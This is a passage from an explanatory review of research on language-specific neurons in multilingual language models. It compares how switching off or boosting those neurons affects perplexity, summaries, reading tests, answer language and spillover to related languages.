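Answers in the wrong language probably don't explain the lower grades alone. Even the intact model answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for Chinese questions in Chinese, yet its Indonesian grade of 4.16 was among the highest. When the researchers raised the Indonesian neurons to their average values on Indonesian text, the share of answers in Indonesian rose to 99 percent, but the grade rose only to 4.28. The same procedure for Vietnamese raised the share from 60 to 97 percent, while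 the grade fell from 3.70 to 3.57.

The language of an answer therefore seems to have had little effect on GPT-4's scores, unless the intervention harmed the text enough to cancel the benefit. If so, a switch to fluent English would explain only a little of the fall from 4.30 to 2.46, and the answers themselves must have become worse. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the damaged model answered in the right language, which would have helped settle this.

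### An almost total collapse in summaries

The other early experiment had a far more dramatic result. Zhao and colleagues asked two smaller chat models, Vicuna and Mistral, to summarise news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's summary and a reference summary. If the reference is "storm closes northern port" and the model writes "storm shuts port", the series is "storm, port". That is two of the reference's four words and two of the model's three, which ROUGE-L combines into a score of 57 out of 100.

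With about 0.13 percent of its neurons switched off, Vicuna's average score fell from 26.6 to 0.37. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 26.7. Mistral's average fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Chinese dominates these averages, because Vicuna's intact score was 61.1 for Chinese and only 10.4 for Spanish. But scores collapsed in all four languages. Vicuna's French score fell from 14.2 to 0.83, and its Chinese score fell to 0.00.

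Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models can no longer generate meaningful content, although they print no examples. ROUGE-L alone couldn't establish this, because a good English summary of a Chinese article would also score about zero. The French score of 0.83 does suggest broken text, though, because an English summary of a French article would usually share at least a few names with the reference and so should score higher.

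Vicuna lost 99 percent of its score, while LLaMA-2 lost about half the points it could have lost. These losses aren't directly comparable because the scores use different scales and LLaMA-2 was ten times as large. The Vicuna experiment also switched off parts of attention, which LAPE leaves unchanged.

How the neurons are selected probably matters most. Zhao and colleagues used PLND, which, unlike LAPE, doesn't compare languages. Their full sets include neurons the model also uses for English.

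In a later test, Zhao and colleagues switched off a language's neurons only in the last two of Vicuna's 32 layers, or the last three of Mistral's. This time the average fell only from 26.6 to 25.7 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 24.3 in Mistral, and English summaries did not get worse. They say scores did not collapse as they had earlier because this test spared the neurons associated with English.

But the later test also left some thirty layers untouched, so we can't tell from it which of the two changes saved the summaries. The researchers found limited overlap between English and the other languages, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the size of the overlap depends on which language's total it is divided by. If English had 20,000 neurons, French had 4,000, and 1,000 belonged to both, the overlap would be 5 percent of the English set but 25 percent of the French one. Zhao and colleagues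 take the limited overlap as a sign that English has an especially large set. If so, the shared neurons could still make up a good part of the French set.

An appendix compares switching off the full sets of neurons with sparing those shared with English, but only for Mistral on maths problems. Sparing the shared neurons modestly reduced the average loss in the other languages, from 8.0 to 6.1 points. The appendix's figures for the full sets exactly match a result from the main tests by layer, so the researchers had apparently switched off the shared neurons in that test after all. They may have done the same in the last-layer summarisation test.

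The collapse in the summaries may depend more on which layers the neurons are in than on whether languages share them. When Zhao and colleagues switched off only the selected neurons in the middle layers, Vicuna's comprehension scores fell about as far in English as in other languages, so those neurons seem to be needed for every language. Asking Vicuna to summarise English articles with the complete French set off would test whether this ruined the summaries, but the published comparison has no English scores. The researchers also didn't test summaries with the full sets off but the shared neurons left on, or compare switching off the last layers' selected neurons with and without the shared ones. The collapse therefore shows that the models need these neurons for French, but not that the neurons are specific to French.

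### Larger sets and shared neurons

Switching off more of the neurons that LAPE identifies does more damage. Tang and colleagues widened their selection step by step from 0 to 10 percent of the neurons in LLaMA-2 and switched off the French ones each time. French perplexity rose significantly, and Spanish perplexity rose too. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text from after September 2022, which the model could not have seen in training.

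The number of neurons isn't a good guide to the damage across languages, however. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, give exact figures for the 7-billion-weight BLOOM. They ran 100 Bible verses through the model in each of nine languages and averaged every neuron's value over each verse. A neuron that takes similar, large values on most verses in one language makes those verses look alike inside the model. The researchers calculated how much each neuron adds to this likeness in each language, and selected the neurons whose contribution to one language stood far above their own average over all nine. They then measured perplexity on news articles with each set off:

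| Language | Neurons switched off | Intact perplexity | Perplexity afterwards | Rise | Rise with a random 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.5% | 10.8 | 12.7 | 17% | 10% |
| French | 2.9% | 9.6 | 11.5 | 20% | 10% |
| English | 3.2% | 13.9 | 17.0 | 22% | 12% |
| Portuguese | 1.8% | 11.2 | 14.2 | 27% | 11% |
| Chinese | 6.3% | 24.0 | 35.3 | 47% | 11% |
| Vietnamese | 9.3% | 10.1 | 18.5 | 83% | 12% |
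| Hindi | 4.5% | 11.1 | 35.6 | 220% | 10% |
| Arabic | 9.4% | 14.5 | 59.1 | 309% | 12% |
| Indonesian | 3.1% | 20.6 | 328 | 1,498% | 13% |

The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token is one divided by the perplexity. For Spanish, this probability falls from 9 to 8 percent, so the model can almost certainly still write Spanish. For Indonesian, it falls from 5 to 0.3 percent, yet the French and Indonesian sets of neurons are nearly the same size.

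The amount of training data may be part of the reason. Indonesian makes up 1.4 percent of BLOOM's training text and French 14 percent, so the model may have fewer other neurons to rely on for Indonesian. But the model's Chinese deteriorated more than its French, even though Chinese makes up 18 percent of the text.

Another possible explanation is the selection rule. If a neuron contributes 1 each to Spanish and Portuguese and 0 to the other seven languages, its mean contribution is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so its contribution to Spanish is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Zeng and colleagues give 2 as an example of a threshold. At that threshold, the neuron is selected for neither language, whereas a neuron that contributes only to Spanish reaches 2.83 and is selected. Neurons shared by French, Spanish and Portuguese would therefore stay on when any one of these languages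 is the target. Indonesian, Hindi and Arabic have no such close relative among the nine languages.

This is a conjecture, but Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* that shared neurons matter to the target language. They studied a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with extra training on maths problems in ten languages. They selected neurons with the variant of LAPE that also rewards a high firing rate, then sorted them by the number of languages in which they fire often. On average, each language other than English had 613 neurons of its own and 2,006 that it shared with some of the other languages but not all. Switching off both groups lowered accuracy in the target language more than switching off only its own neurons.

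The larger set is over four times the size of the smaller one, which could account for some of the extra damage but not all of it, because the corresponding sets for other languages did much less harm to the same target. The kind of damage is less clear. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the text was in the right language, so a German problem solved correctly in English counted as a failure. Their coloured grids of accuracy changes don't separate wrong numbers from answers in the wrong language.

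English was the exception. The method found only 46 neurons specific to English and 603 that English shared with some other languages, and switching them off had a negligible effect on the model's English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, for English, the model relies on neurons it uses for nearly all the languages. If so, removing English would require switching off neurons that the model also needs for other languages.

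### Answers in another language

A multilingual model doesn't settle on a language once at the start. At every step it computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at the start of an answer to a French question, the best French token has a score of 5, the best English one 4 and the best Spanish one 2. Ignoring all other tokens, the French token has a probability of

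e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴ + e²) ≈ 71%

and the English one 26 percent. If switching off the French neurons lowers the French score to 3, the English token leads with 67 percent, and French drops to 24. A program that always picks the most probable token will now begin in English, and each English word makes the next one more likely to be English. A moderate change in scores can replace the whole answer, even if the model could still continue a French text well.

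Experiments that push neurons up instead of switching them off confirm that language-specific neurons affect which language the model writes in. In their test without a prompt, Kojima and colleagues set all 2,000 of a language's neurons to fixed values. The share of texts in the desired language, averaged over six languages, rose from 9 to 88 percent in the smallest XGLM, but only from 15 to 36 percent in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2. The 1.7-billion-weight BLOOM wrote no German texts out of 100 before the intervention and 86 afterwards, although German isn't listed among the languages in its training data. So a model may be able to write a language even if it never does so without intervention.

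These figures come from software that identifies which language a text is in, so they don't measure how well the text is written. One of the Spanish texts from XGLM is a list of South American countries in which Colombia and Paraguay each appear at least three times. In a translation task, LLaMA-2 with its Chinese neurons fixed wrote a fluent Chinese sentence but replaced "Machu Picchu" with the name of a ridge that doesn't seem to exist.

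Switching off the question language's neurons while raising the target language's gets the model to answer in the target language more often than raising alone. When Tang and colleagues did this to LLaMA-2's Spanish and Chinese neurons, the model answered a Spanish question about time management with sensible tips in Chinese, apart from a stray English "Time" at the start. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B in 21 languages, with six simple questions such as "What is your name?" Adding the target language's average values to its neurons produced answers in that language 43 percent of the time. Also setting the question language's neurons to zero raised this to 55 percent. These figures are for neurons selected from the lowest 5 percent of LAPE scores. With the lowest 1 percent, they were 31 and 42 percent.

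Some of these answers fit their questions surprisingly well. When the model was asked its name in French, with the French neurons switched off and the activations of the Korean ones raised, it answered in Korean that it was Kim Min-su.

Gurgurov and colleagues put 70 English questions to Llama-3.1-8B and switched off the neurons of one major language after another, without pushing the model towards any other language. With the English neurons off, a few answers came in Spanish, French or Russian. With French off too, the model answered mainly in Russian, and sometimes in Italian, Spanish or Arabic. With Spanish, Italian and Portuguese also off, it turned to Russian, Arabic and Chinese. When German, Russian and Arabic were off as well, answers appeared in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. The researchers had not looked for Thai or Vietnamese neurons, because neither language was among the 21 in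 the study. Some English, Spanish and French answers persisted throughout.

This looks like a ranking of languages, in which the next one is used when the first is removed. The Chinese answer about Mount Everest fits this pattern, since Traditional Chinese is the closest alternative to Simplified. But Gurgurov and colleagues got the sequence only by setting the neurons to −1, because setting them to zero did not have the desired effect. In Mistral-Nemo even −2 was too weak, so they used −2.5.

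These values push the model away from English, which is a stronger intervention than removing the neurons. The researchers describe making the change directly after the activation function, which in LLaMA never goes below about −0.28, so a neuron could not reach −1 by itself. A value of −1 also reverses the sign of the neuron's usual contribution, so a neuron that normally makes English words more likely now makes them less likely. One reason such large negative values were needed may be that LAPE finds very few English neurons in this model, between 61 and 151 depending on the cut-off.

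Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test the fluency of such forced output. They also don't report whether the Russian and Thai texts answered the English questions.

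## Can the model still understand the language?

Perplexity can't show whether a model still understands a language. To predict the next token of a French text, the model has to understand the text so far and give the right French token a high probability, and failing at either raises perplexity. Researchers can test comprehension more directly with questions that the model answers without writing the language, for example by choosing a label or one of several answers.

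On tests like these, switching off a language's neurons usually does much less damage than the rise in perplexity suggests. The main exception is Le and Li's method, CRANE. The Vietnamese neurons it found were necessary for a Vietnamese reading test, but they were also necessary for English.

### Judging sentences and finding answers

Mondal and colleagues were trying to improve a model's weaker languages, not remove them. They trained Llama 3.1 and the 12-billion-weight Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks, then tested the models in other languages while holding the test language's neurons at a fixed value. One of the values they tried was zero, which switches the neurons off.

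In the first task, XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score 33 percent. The table shows the accuracy with LAPE neurons set to zero:

| Language | Llama 3.1, intact | Llama 3.1, neurons off | Mistral Nemo, intact | Mistral Nemo, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
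| Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| Urdu | 70.0 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

No score fell by more than 1.5 points, although the same intervention significantly raised perplexity. Training the neurons made no difference to this task either. Llama 3.1 scored 80.1 in Vietnamese whether the researchers trained its Vietnamese neurons or randomly chosen ones.

The other task, XQuAD, gives the model a passage and a question whose answer is a stretch of the passage. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the expected one, while the F1 score also gives credit for answers that share some of its words. Here the damage was much larger:

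| Model and language | Exact match, intact | Exact match, neurons off | F1, intact | F1, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 64.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 77.5 | 63.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 13 | 74.6 | 45.0 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 | 22 | 66.9 | 51.7 |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 14 | 74.9 | 53.3 |

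Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting neurons to zero does not significantly degrade performance. That fits the XNLI results and mostly fits the results for neurons chosen with their own 90th-percentile method, where Llama 3.1 still had exact-match scores of 42, 38 and 55. But it is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which Mistral Nemo loses about two thirds of its exact answers in Vietnamese and Chinese.

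Exact match probably exaggerates the loss of comprehension, because a model can find the right part of a passage and still include an extra word. When the researchers fixed Mistral Nemo's Chinese neurons at their 90th percentile values, exact match fell from 47 to 0 but F1 fell only from 74.9 to 61.6, so the answers must still have contained many of the right words.

Even so, a 14-point fall in Hindi F1 is a real loss. The difference between the tasks may arise because judging whether one sentence contradicts another can require only the gist or a few telling words, whereas a question about a passage usually concerns one particular detail.

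These results are also limited because the models learned both tasks entirely from English examples. The scores therefore measure how well a skill learned in English carries over to text in another language. The English training may have made the models rely more on what the languages share and less on the neurons that the researchers switched off, so a model without this training might do worse.

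### Comparing reading scores with perplexity

A more recent experiment measured both kinds of damage in a model without such training. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used Belebele, a reading test with 900 multiple-choice questions in each language. The intact Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 percent correctly on average, where guessing would give 25. The researchers set each language's neurons to their average value on the other languages. In the table, the rise in perplexity comes from Wikipedia text:

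| Target language | Perplexity multiplied by | Points lost on Belebele |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Vietnamese | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Japanese | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| English | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| French | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Indonesian | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The languages with the largest rise in perplexity also lost the most accuracy, but the loss of accuracy was modest. The average drop was 4.9 points, or 22 percent of the model's margin above guessing. This average includes Chinese, for which the method finds only 27 neurons and switching them off has almost no effect. Of 6,300 answers, 612 changed from right to wrong and 301 from wrong to right.

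The scoring method may have contributed to the drop. The researchers add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and take the answer with the highest total, rather than having the model pick a letter. If an intervention lowers the log-probability of every Spanish token by 0.5, a 12-token answer loses 6 points and a 4-token answer loses only 2. The model then shifts towards short answers even if it understands the passage as well as before.

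If switching off neurons lowered the probability of every Spanish answer equally, the ranking of the answers would not change. Multiple-choice scores are therefore less sensitive than perplexity to a general drop in the probability of Spanish text.

### Answers that fit the question

A model can also show that it has understood a question by answering it in another language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports such answers from LLaMA3-8B. Under the hypothesis, Type-1 neurons carry information from the input language into a form shared by all languages, and Type-2 neurons carry it from there into the output language.

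Switching off the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons made the model write gibberish in every language tested. Switching off the top 1,000 Type-2 neurons also led to gibberish for many questions, but the model sometimes gave a coherent, relevant answer in another language, such as English, so it must have understood those questions.

When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off a model's French neurons and asked it in French for its name, it gave the Korean answer "Kim Min-su". This is evidence of the same kind, but it is weak, because a model could recognise such a common question from a word or two. Nobody has systematically checked how often damaged models answer correctly in the wrong language. Doing so would be a good test of comprehension, and would only require asking harder questions and accepting answers in any language.

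Gibberish is harder to interpret because it could come from a model that no longer understands the question or from one that understands it but can't express the answer.

### When a high loss exaggerates the damage

Switching off some neurons raises the loss on a language so much that the model seems to have lost it entirely. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, compared the average size of each neuron's output on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each of the four, they set to zero the 2 percent of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on it. In a 7-billion-weight Mistral chat model, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than switching off the same number of random neurons, which makes perplexity over 5,000 times higher than with the random neurons off.

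For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among Mistral's 32,768 tokens would have a loss of 10.4. Adding 8.58 to the loss of a model that knows some Chinese brings the loss near or above that level. Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of removing such neurons "functionally catastrophic". But they did not test whether the model could still read Chinese, and a loss this high doesn't prove that it couldn't.

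A model can have a high loss merely because it gives all Chinese tokens a very low probability. In an invented Spanish example, a model reading a story about a dog gives Spanish tokens 99 percent of the probability and English tokens 1 percent. Half of the Spanish share goes to the correct word, "perro", so the loss is −ln 0.495, or 0.70. If a mask lowers the score of every Spanish token by 8, the Spanish share falls to 3.2 percent and "perro" to 1.6 percent. The loss rises to 4.1, and perplexity on this word is 31 times as high. Yet "perro" is still the most likely Spanish word by the same margin, so the model has followed the story as well as it did before.

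Logit calibration corrects for this by adjusting the tokens' scores, which are also called logits. Shilov and colleagues used calibration when they removed the Spanish part of their small bilingual model, because otherwise the loss could be superficially high. They trained one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, called a bias, and the model adds it to that token's score at every position. The training minimises

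Spanish loss + 100 × English loss

The weight of 100 keeps the biases from improving Spanish in ways that make English worse. In the invented example, a bias of +8 on every Spanish token would undo the mask completely and bring the loss back to 0.70.

Calibration cannot teach the model Spanish, because a token's bias is the same whatever the text. The biases can reflect that "perro" is a more common word than "perol" (a cooking pot), but they can't make "perro" more likely in a story about a dog. If the loss is still high after calibration, the model is probably no longer making good use of the context. If the loss returns to its level before masking, the mask had mainly lowered the probability of Spanish tokens in general.

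The correction may still be incomplete because the same bias applies to Spanish and English text. If making Spanish tokens more likely would worsen predictions on English text, training won't raise their probability far enough. A calibrated loss can therefore overstate the damage, though less than a raw loss does.

Armstrong and colleagues report raw losses. They subtract the effect of a random mask, which corrects for general damage but not for a drop in the probability of Chinese tokens, because masking random neurons would not cause that drop. They also found that the Chinese and Spanish neurons are concentrated in the last layers, where the model selects its output words. This makes it more plausible that part of the very large Chinese loss comes from a change in word selection rather than from lost comprehension. Calibrating the masked model would show how large that part is.

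### Which value switches a neuron off?

All these results also depend on the value at which the researchers hold the neurons. Setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution, but later layers have adapted in training to the values it usually takes, and zero may be ordinary or very unusual for that neuron.

Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron to zero does not necessarily switch it off. Their statistics for Llama 3.1 seem to support this. On Vietnamese text, the average neuron value is −0.26 and three quarters of the values are below −0.05, so setting a typical neuron to zero raises its value.

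These statistics describe neurons in general, but the neurons LAPE selects are not typical. According to the distribution-aware paper, LAPE's Vietnamese neurons in the same model have an average gate value of +0.52 on Vietnamese text, so setting them to zero is a substantial drop.

The 10th percentile for Vietnamese is −0.67, which is below the lowest value the gate function can output, so the statistics must describe another point in the computation, most likely the gate function's input. Setting the gate's output to −0.67 would do more than switch the neuron off, as did the −1 that Gurgurov and colleagues used.

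Mondal and colleagues tried several settings on the question-answering task. These are the exact-match scores for Llama 3.1 with LAPE neurons, with F1 in brackets. The averages and percentiles are those of the test language itself:

| Neurons fixed at | Vietnamese | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fixed | 41 (73.5) | 38 (64.1) | 56 (77.5) |
| 90th percentile | 31 (69.5) | 36 (65.4) | 3 (56.1) |
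| Average | 40 (72.9) | 40 (65.5) | 10 (62.8) |
| Zero | 32 (69.2) | 23 (49.9) | 33 (63.2) |
| 10th percentile | 10 (43.2) | 37 (62.8) | 33 (63.2) |
| 5th percentile | 4 (35.8) | 38 (62.8) | 20 (49.1) |

The most harmful setting differs by language. In Vietnamese, low percentiles do far more damage than zero, while in Hindi only zero does much damage. The Hindi neurons may be active on nearly every Hindi token, so even their 5th percentile is above zero. The 10th percentile would then be a normal value for them, and zero an abnormally low one.

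The Chinese column is odder. Fixing the neurons at their own average for Chinese lowered exact match to 10, much further than zero did. An average value keeps the neuron at its usual level but removes its variation from one token to the next, and the model may need that variation to mark exactly where an answer begins and ends. (The Chinese results for zero and for the 10th percentile are identical, which may be a copying error.)

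The distribution-aware paper compares zero with a different alternative, the neuron's average on the *other* languages. The table gives the rise in loss on the target language in Llama-3.1-8B, for the neurons chosen by the new method:

| Target language | Neurons at zero | Neurons at their average on other languages | Neurons with a negative average on the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.01 | 1.47 | 70% |
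| Spanish | 0.17 | 1.84 | 2% |
| French | 0.30 | 1.21 | 1% |
| Japanese | 0.83 | 1.60 | 2% |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 1.66 | 2% |
| Indonesian | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0% |

The English neurons are already close to zero on English text, so setting them to their average on other languages (0.69) changes them much more than setting them to zero. The paper describes the two settings as relatively similar for the remaining languages, but the Spanish loss rises eleven times as much with the average as with zero, and the French loss four times as much.

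This is surprising, because the Spanish neurons' average on other languages is −0.01, almost zero. A handful of unusual neurons could be responsible. About 12 of the 616 Spanish neurons (2%) behave like the English ones, with negative values on Spanish. Setting these neurons to zero would barely change them, whereas their average on other languages might be well above zero. Indonesian, which has almost no such neurons, also shows the smallest difference between the two settings. If this guess is right, a dozen neurons cause most of the damage to Spanish in this experiment, and the damage doesn't show when they are set to zero.

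Raising a neuron to 0.69 may not count as switching it off, because on English text it gives later layers a false signal that the text is in some other language. In a separate test, the researchers did this to the English neurons with negative averages while activating another language's neurons, and the model switched from English to that language 75 percent of the time. When they used the English neurons with positive averages instead, it switched only 15 percent of the time. The 6.6-point loss on the English reading test could therefore reflect confusion about which language the text is in, as well as missing ability.

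### A mask that does harm comprehension

Le and Li set neurons to zero in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 and tested it with multiple-choice questions. They used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, for English; C-Eval, a similar collection, for Chinese; and Belebele, a reading test, for Vietnamese. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right.

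Switching off LAPE's neurons did almost nothing. The English mask left the English score at 45.8, the Chinese mask lowered the Chinese score from 34.7 to 34.1, and the Vietnamese mask raised the Vietnamese score from 37.2 to 38.3. CRANE's neurons had a much larger effect:

| Neurons off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| CRANE English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
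| CRANE Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| CRANE Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

With CRANE's Vietnamese neurons switched off, the model scores no better than chance on the Vietnamese test. This is the clearest case so far of a mask that destroys comprehension. But the same mask also removes half of the model's lead over chance in English (10.6 of 20.8 points) and two thirds of its lead in Chinese. English falls almost as far with the Vietnamese neurons off as with the English ones off, so CRANE's Vietnamese set must contain many neurons used for several languages.

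The three tests also measure different things. MMLU and C-Eval require knowledge of subjects such as law and chemistry as well as comprehension, so a model can fail a chemistry question that it understands. The intact model scored much closer to chance in Chinese and Vietnamese than in English. A 10-point drop in English is therefore not directly comparable with a 15-point drop in Vietnamese.

The Chinese mask is a failure on this test. It lowered the Chinese score by only 1.6 points, less than the random control did, and lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8. Yet it clearly harmed Chinese writing. Another language model graded the model's answers to open-ended questions, with these results:

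| Neurons off | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 1.93 | 2.37 |
| LAPE English | 3.04 | 2.01 | 2.29 |
| LAPE Vietnamese | 3.33 | 2.26 | 2.24 |
| LAPE Chinese | 3.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| CRANE English | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.24 |
| CRANE Vietnamese | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| CRANE Chinese | 2.57 | 1.59 | 1.47 |
| Random control for English | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Random control for Vietnamese | 2.73 | 1.86 | 1.43 |
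| Random control for Chinese | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.16 |

Switching off CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese grade from 2.37 to 1.47, while switching off random neurons as a control lowered it only to 2.16. This looks like a loss of writing ability with comprehension mostly intact, but the difference could be an accident of which random neurons were drawn, because the random control for Vietnamese lowered the Chinese grade even further, to 1.43. The grades are also noisy. Switching off LAPE's Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese grade by a third of a point. Le and Li treat the open-ended results only as supporting evidence.

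CRANE also combines the damage to the target language and the preservation of the others into a single score, LangSpec-F1, where higher means more selective. On the written answers, CRANE's English neurons score 0.53, but the random neurons used as a control score 0.44, more than CRANE's Vietnamese neurons (0.13). Because random neurons can score this well, LangSpec-F1 is weak evidence that any set of neurons is language-specific.

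The random masks also raise doubts about the comparison between CRANE and LAPE. Le and Li say they matched the number of neurons across methods. Yet the random control for English lowered the English grade by 1.13, while switching off LAPE's English neurons lowered it by 0.19. If both sets were small, switching off random neurons should have done almost no harm, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The random masks may have matched CRANE's sets in size, while LAPE's sets were much smaller. LAPE's weak results would then be partly due to how few neurons it switched off.

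The two sets could also have been the same size, and switching off LAPE's set did less harm because LAPE avoids neurons that fire on every language. Or the random set may have included a few neurons that the whole model depends on. Armstrong and colleagues guard against this by excluding the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest average activity from both their masks and their random controls, because switching those off degrades everything at once. Publishing the number of neurons in each mask and repeating the random draw several times would help decide between these explanations.

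Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless cite LAPE's near-zero LangSpec-F1 as proof that a neuron's preference for a language doesn't make the neuron necessary for that language. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that LLaMA-2 can answer multiple-choice questions without those neurons. In other models, switching off LAPE neurons clearly worsened text prediction and answers to questions about a passage.

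Finally, Le and Li applied the base model's neuron lists, unchanged, to the chat version of LLaMA-2. On the multiple-choice tests, the Vietnamese mask was more selective in the chat version than in the base model. It lowered the Vietnamese score from 40.7 to 28.7, but the English score only from 47.2 to 44.3 and the Chinese score from 34.9 to 32.8. So after the later training, the model still relied on at least some of these neurons to read Vietnamese. The Chinese mask again lowered the Vietnamese score more (3.3 points) than the Chinese score (0.3 points).

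The chat model's written answers started with much higher grades, so they had more room to fall. Switching off LAPE's neurons still changed no grade by more than about 0.3. Switching off CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade from 7.01 to 4.94 and the Chinese grade from 6.83 to 5.51, but hardly lowered the English grade. Switching off CRANE's English neurons hurt Vietnamese the most, lowering its grade to 3.24, while the English grade fell less, from 7.99 to 5.94.

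## What happens to the other languages?

Switching off the neurons that CRANE identified as English lowered a chat model's Vietnamese grade more than its English grade. Most studies of language-specific neurons report much less harm to other languages, and some report almost none. Their evidence comes mainly from perplexity, and it looks weaker when the models have to write text.

### Reading a matrix of languages

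To look for spillover, researchers switch off each language's neurons in turn and test all the languages every time. The results form a matrix. In the one below, each row is the language whose neurons are off and each column is the language tested. (Some papers swap the two.) The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the damage to the target languages, and every other cell shows spillover. The numbers are percentage rises in perplexity that Zeng and colleagues measured in the 7-billion-weight BLOOM, for six of their nine languages:

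| Neurons off | English | French | Spanish | Portuguese | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| French | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spanish | 2 | 4 | 17 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Portuguese | 1 | 2 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic | 55 | 49 | 48 | 50 | 309 | 80 |
| Indonesian | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1,498 |

The largest number in every row is on the diagonal, so switching off a language's neurons hurts that language most. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the other languages remain largely unchanged. But switching off the Arabic neurons hurts English, French, Spanish and Portuguese about two to three times as much as switching off each language's own neurons. Switching off a random 10 percent of the model's neurons, slightly more than the Arabic set contains, raises perplexity by only 10 to 13 percent, so the Arabic set must include general-purpose neurons.

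The other rows show much less damage to the languages that weren't targeted, perhaps partly because the selection rule tends to skip neurons that French, Spanish and Portuguese share. Switching off the Spanish neurons harms the related languages, Portuguese and French, only slightly more than the rest.

### Spillover in written answers

Tang and colleagues also found that perplexity rose mostly on the diagonal when they switched off LAPE neurons. They call the effects on other languages negligible, apart from an exchange of damage between Chinese and Japanese. But GPT-4's grades for the written answers show spillover everywhere. The table gives the number of points each language lost compared with the intact model:

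| Neurons off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

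Switching off the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, close to the 2.01 it fell to when the Spanish neurons were off. French scored 2.57 with the Spanish neurons off and 2.50 with its own off. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish scores by about a point each, slightly more than it lowered the Vietnamese score.

All 30 cells off the diagonal show a loss. The average loss is 1.39 points on the diagonal and 0.63 off it, so by this measure the target language loses only about twice as much as the others. The random control barely changed the average grade.

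Perplexity may hide this kind of damage because it is measured by having the model predict each next token of a correct text. When the model writes an answer, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose a mask raises the chance that any given token is bad from 0.5 to 1 percent. Perplexity hardly changes, but the share of 200-token answers with at least one bad token rises from 63 to 87 percent.

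Perplexity has no upper limit, so a very large rise in the target language makes the changes in other languages look small. Answer grades can't fall below 1, which limits how far the target language's grade can drop below the others. The grades therefore probably understate selectivity, but they are closer to what a user of the damaged model would notice.

### Family, script and starting level

Grouping the off-diagonal cells of Tang and colleagues' table by the relation between the two languages gives these average losses:

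| Pair | Average loss in grade |
|---|---|
| French and Spanish | 1.42 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 0.82 |
| Other pairs written in Latin letters | 0.77 |
| Pairs with different scripts | 0.42 |

French and Spanish have a common ancestor and many similar words. Switching off the neurons for either one damages the other as much as the average mask damages its own target language.

Chinese and Japanese belong to different families but share many characters. Tang and colleagues found that about 25 percent of the two languages' neurons overlap, and they suggest the shared characters are the reason. A shared script also seems to matter among Latin-script languages. Vietnamese and Indonesian are unrelated to French, to Spanish and to each other, yet such pairs lose almost twice as much as pairs with different scripts. Loanwords could explain some of this, and single grades are noisy, so the exact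 sizes of these gaps mean little.

Neither script nor family explains the remaining 0.42 points. LAPE selects neurons that fire often in at least one language, and some of them probably contribute a little to processing other languages too.

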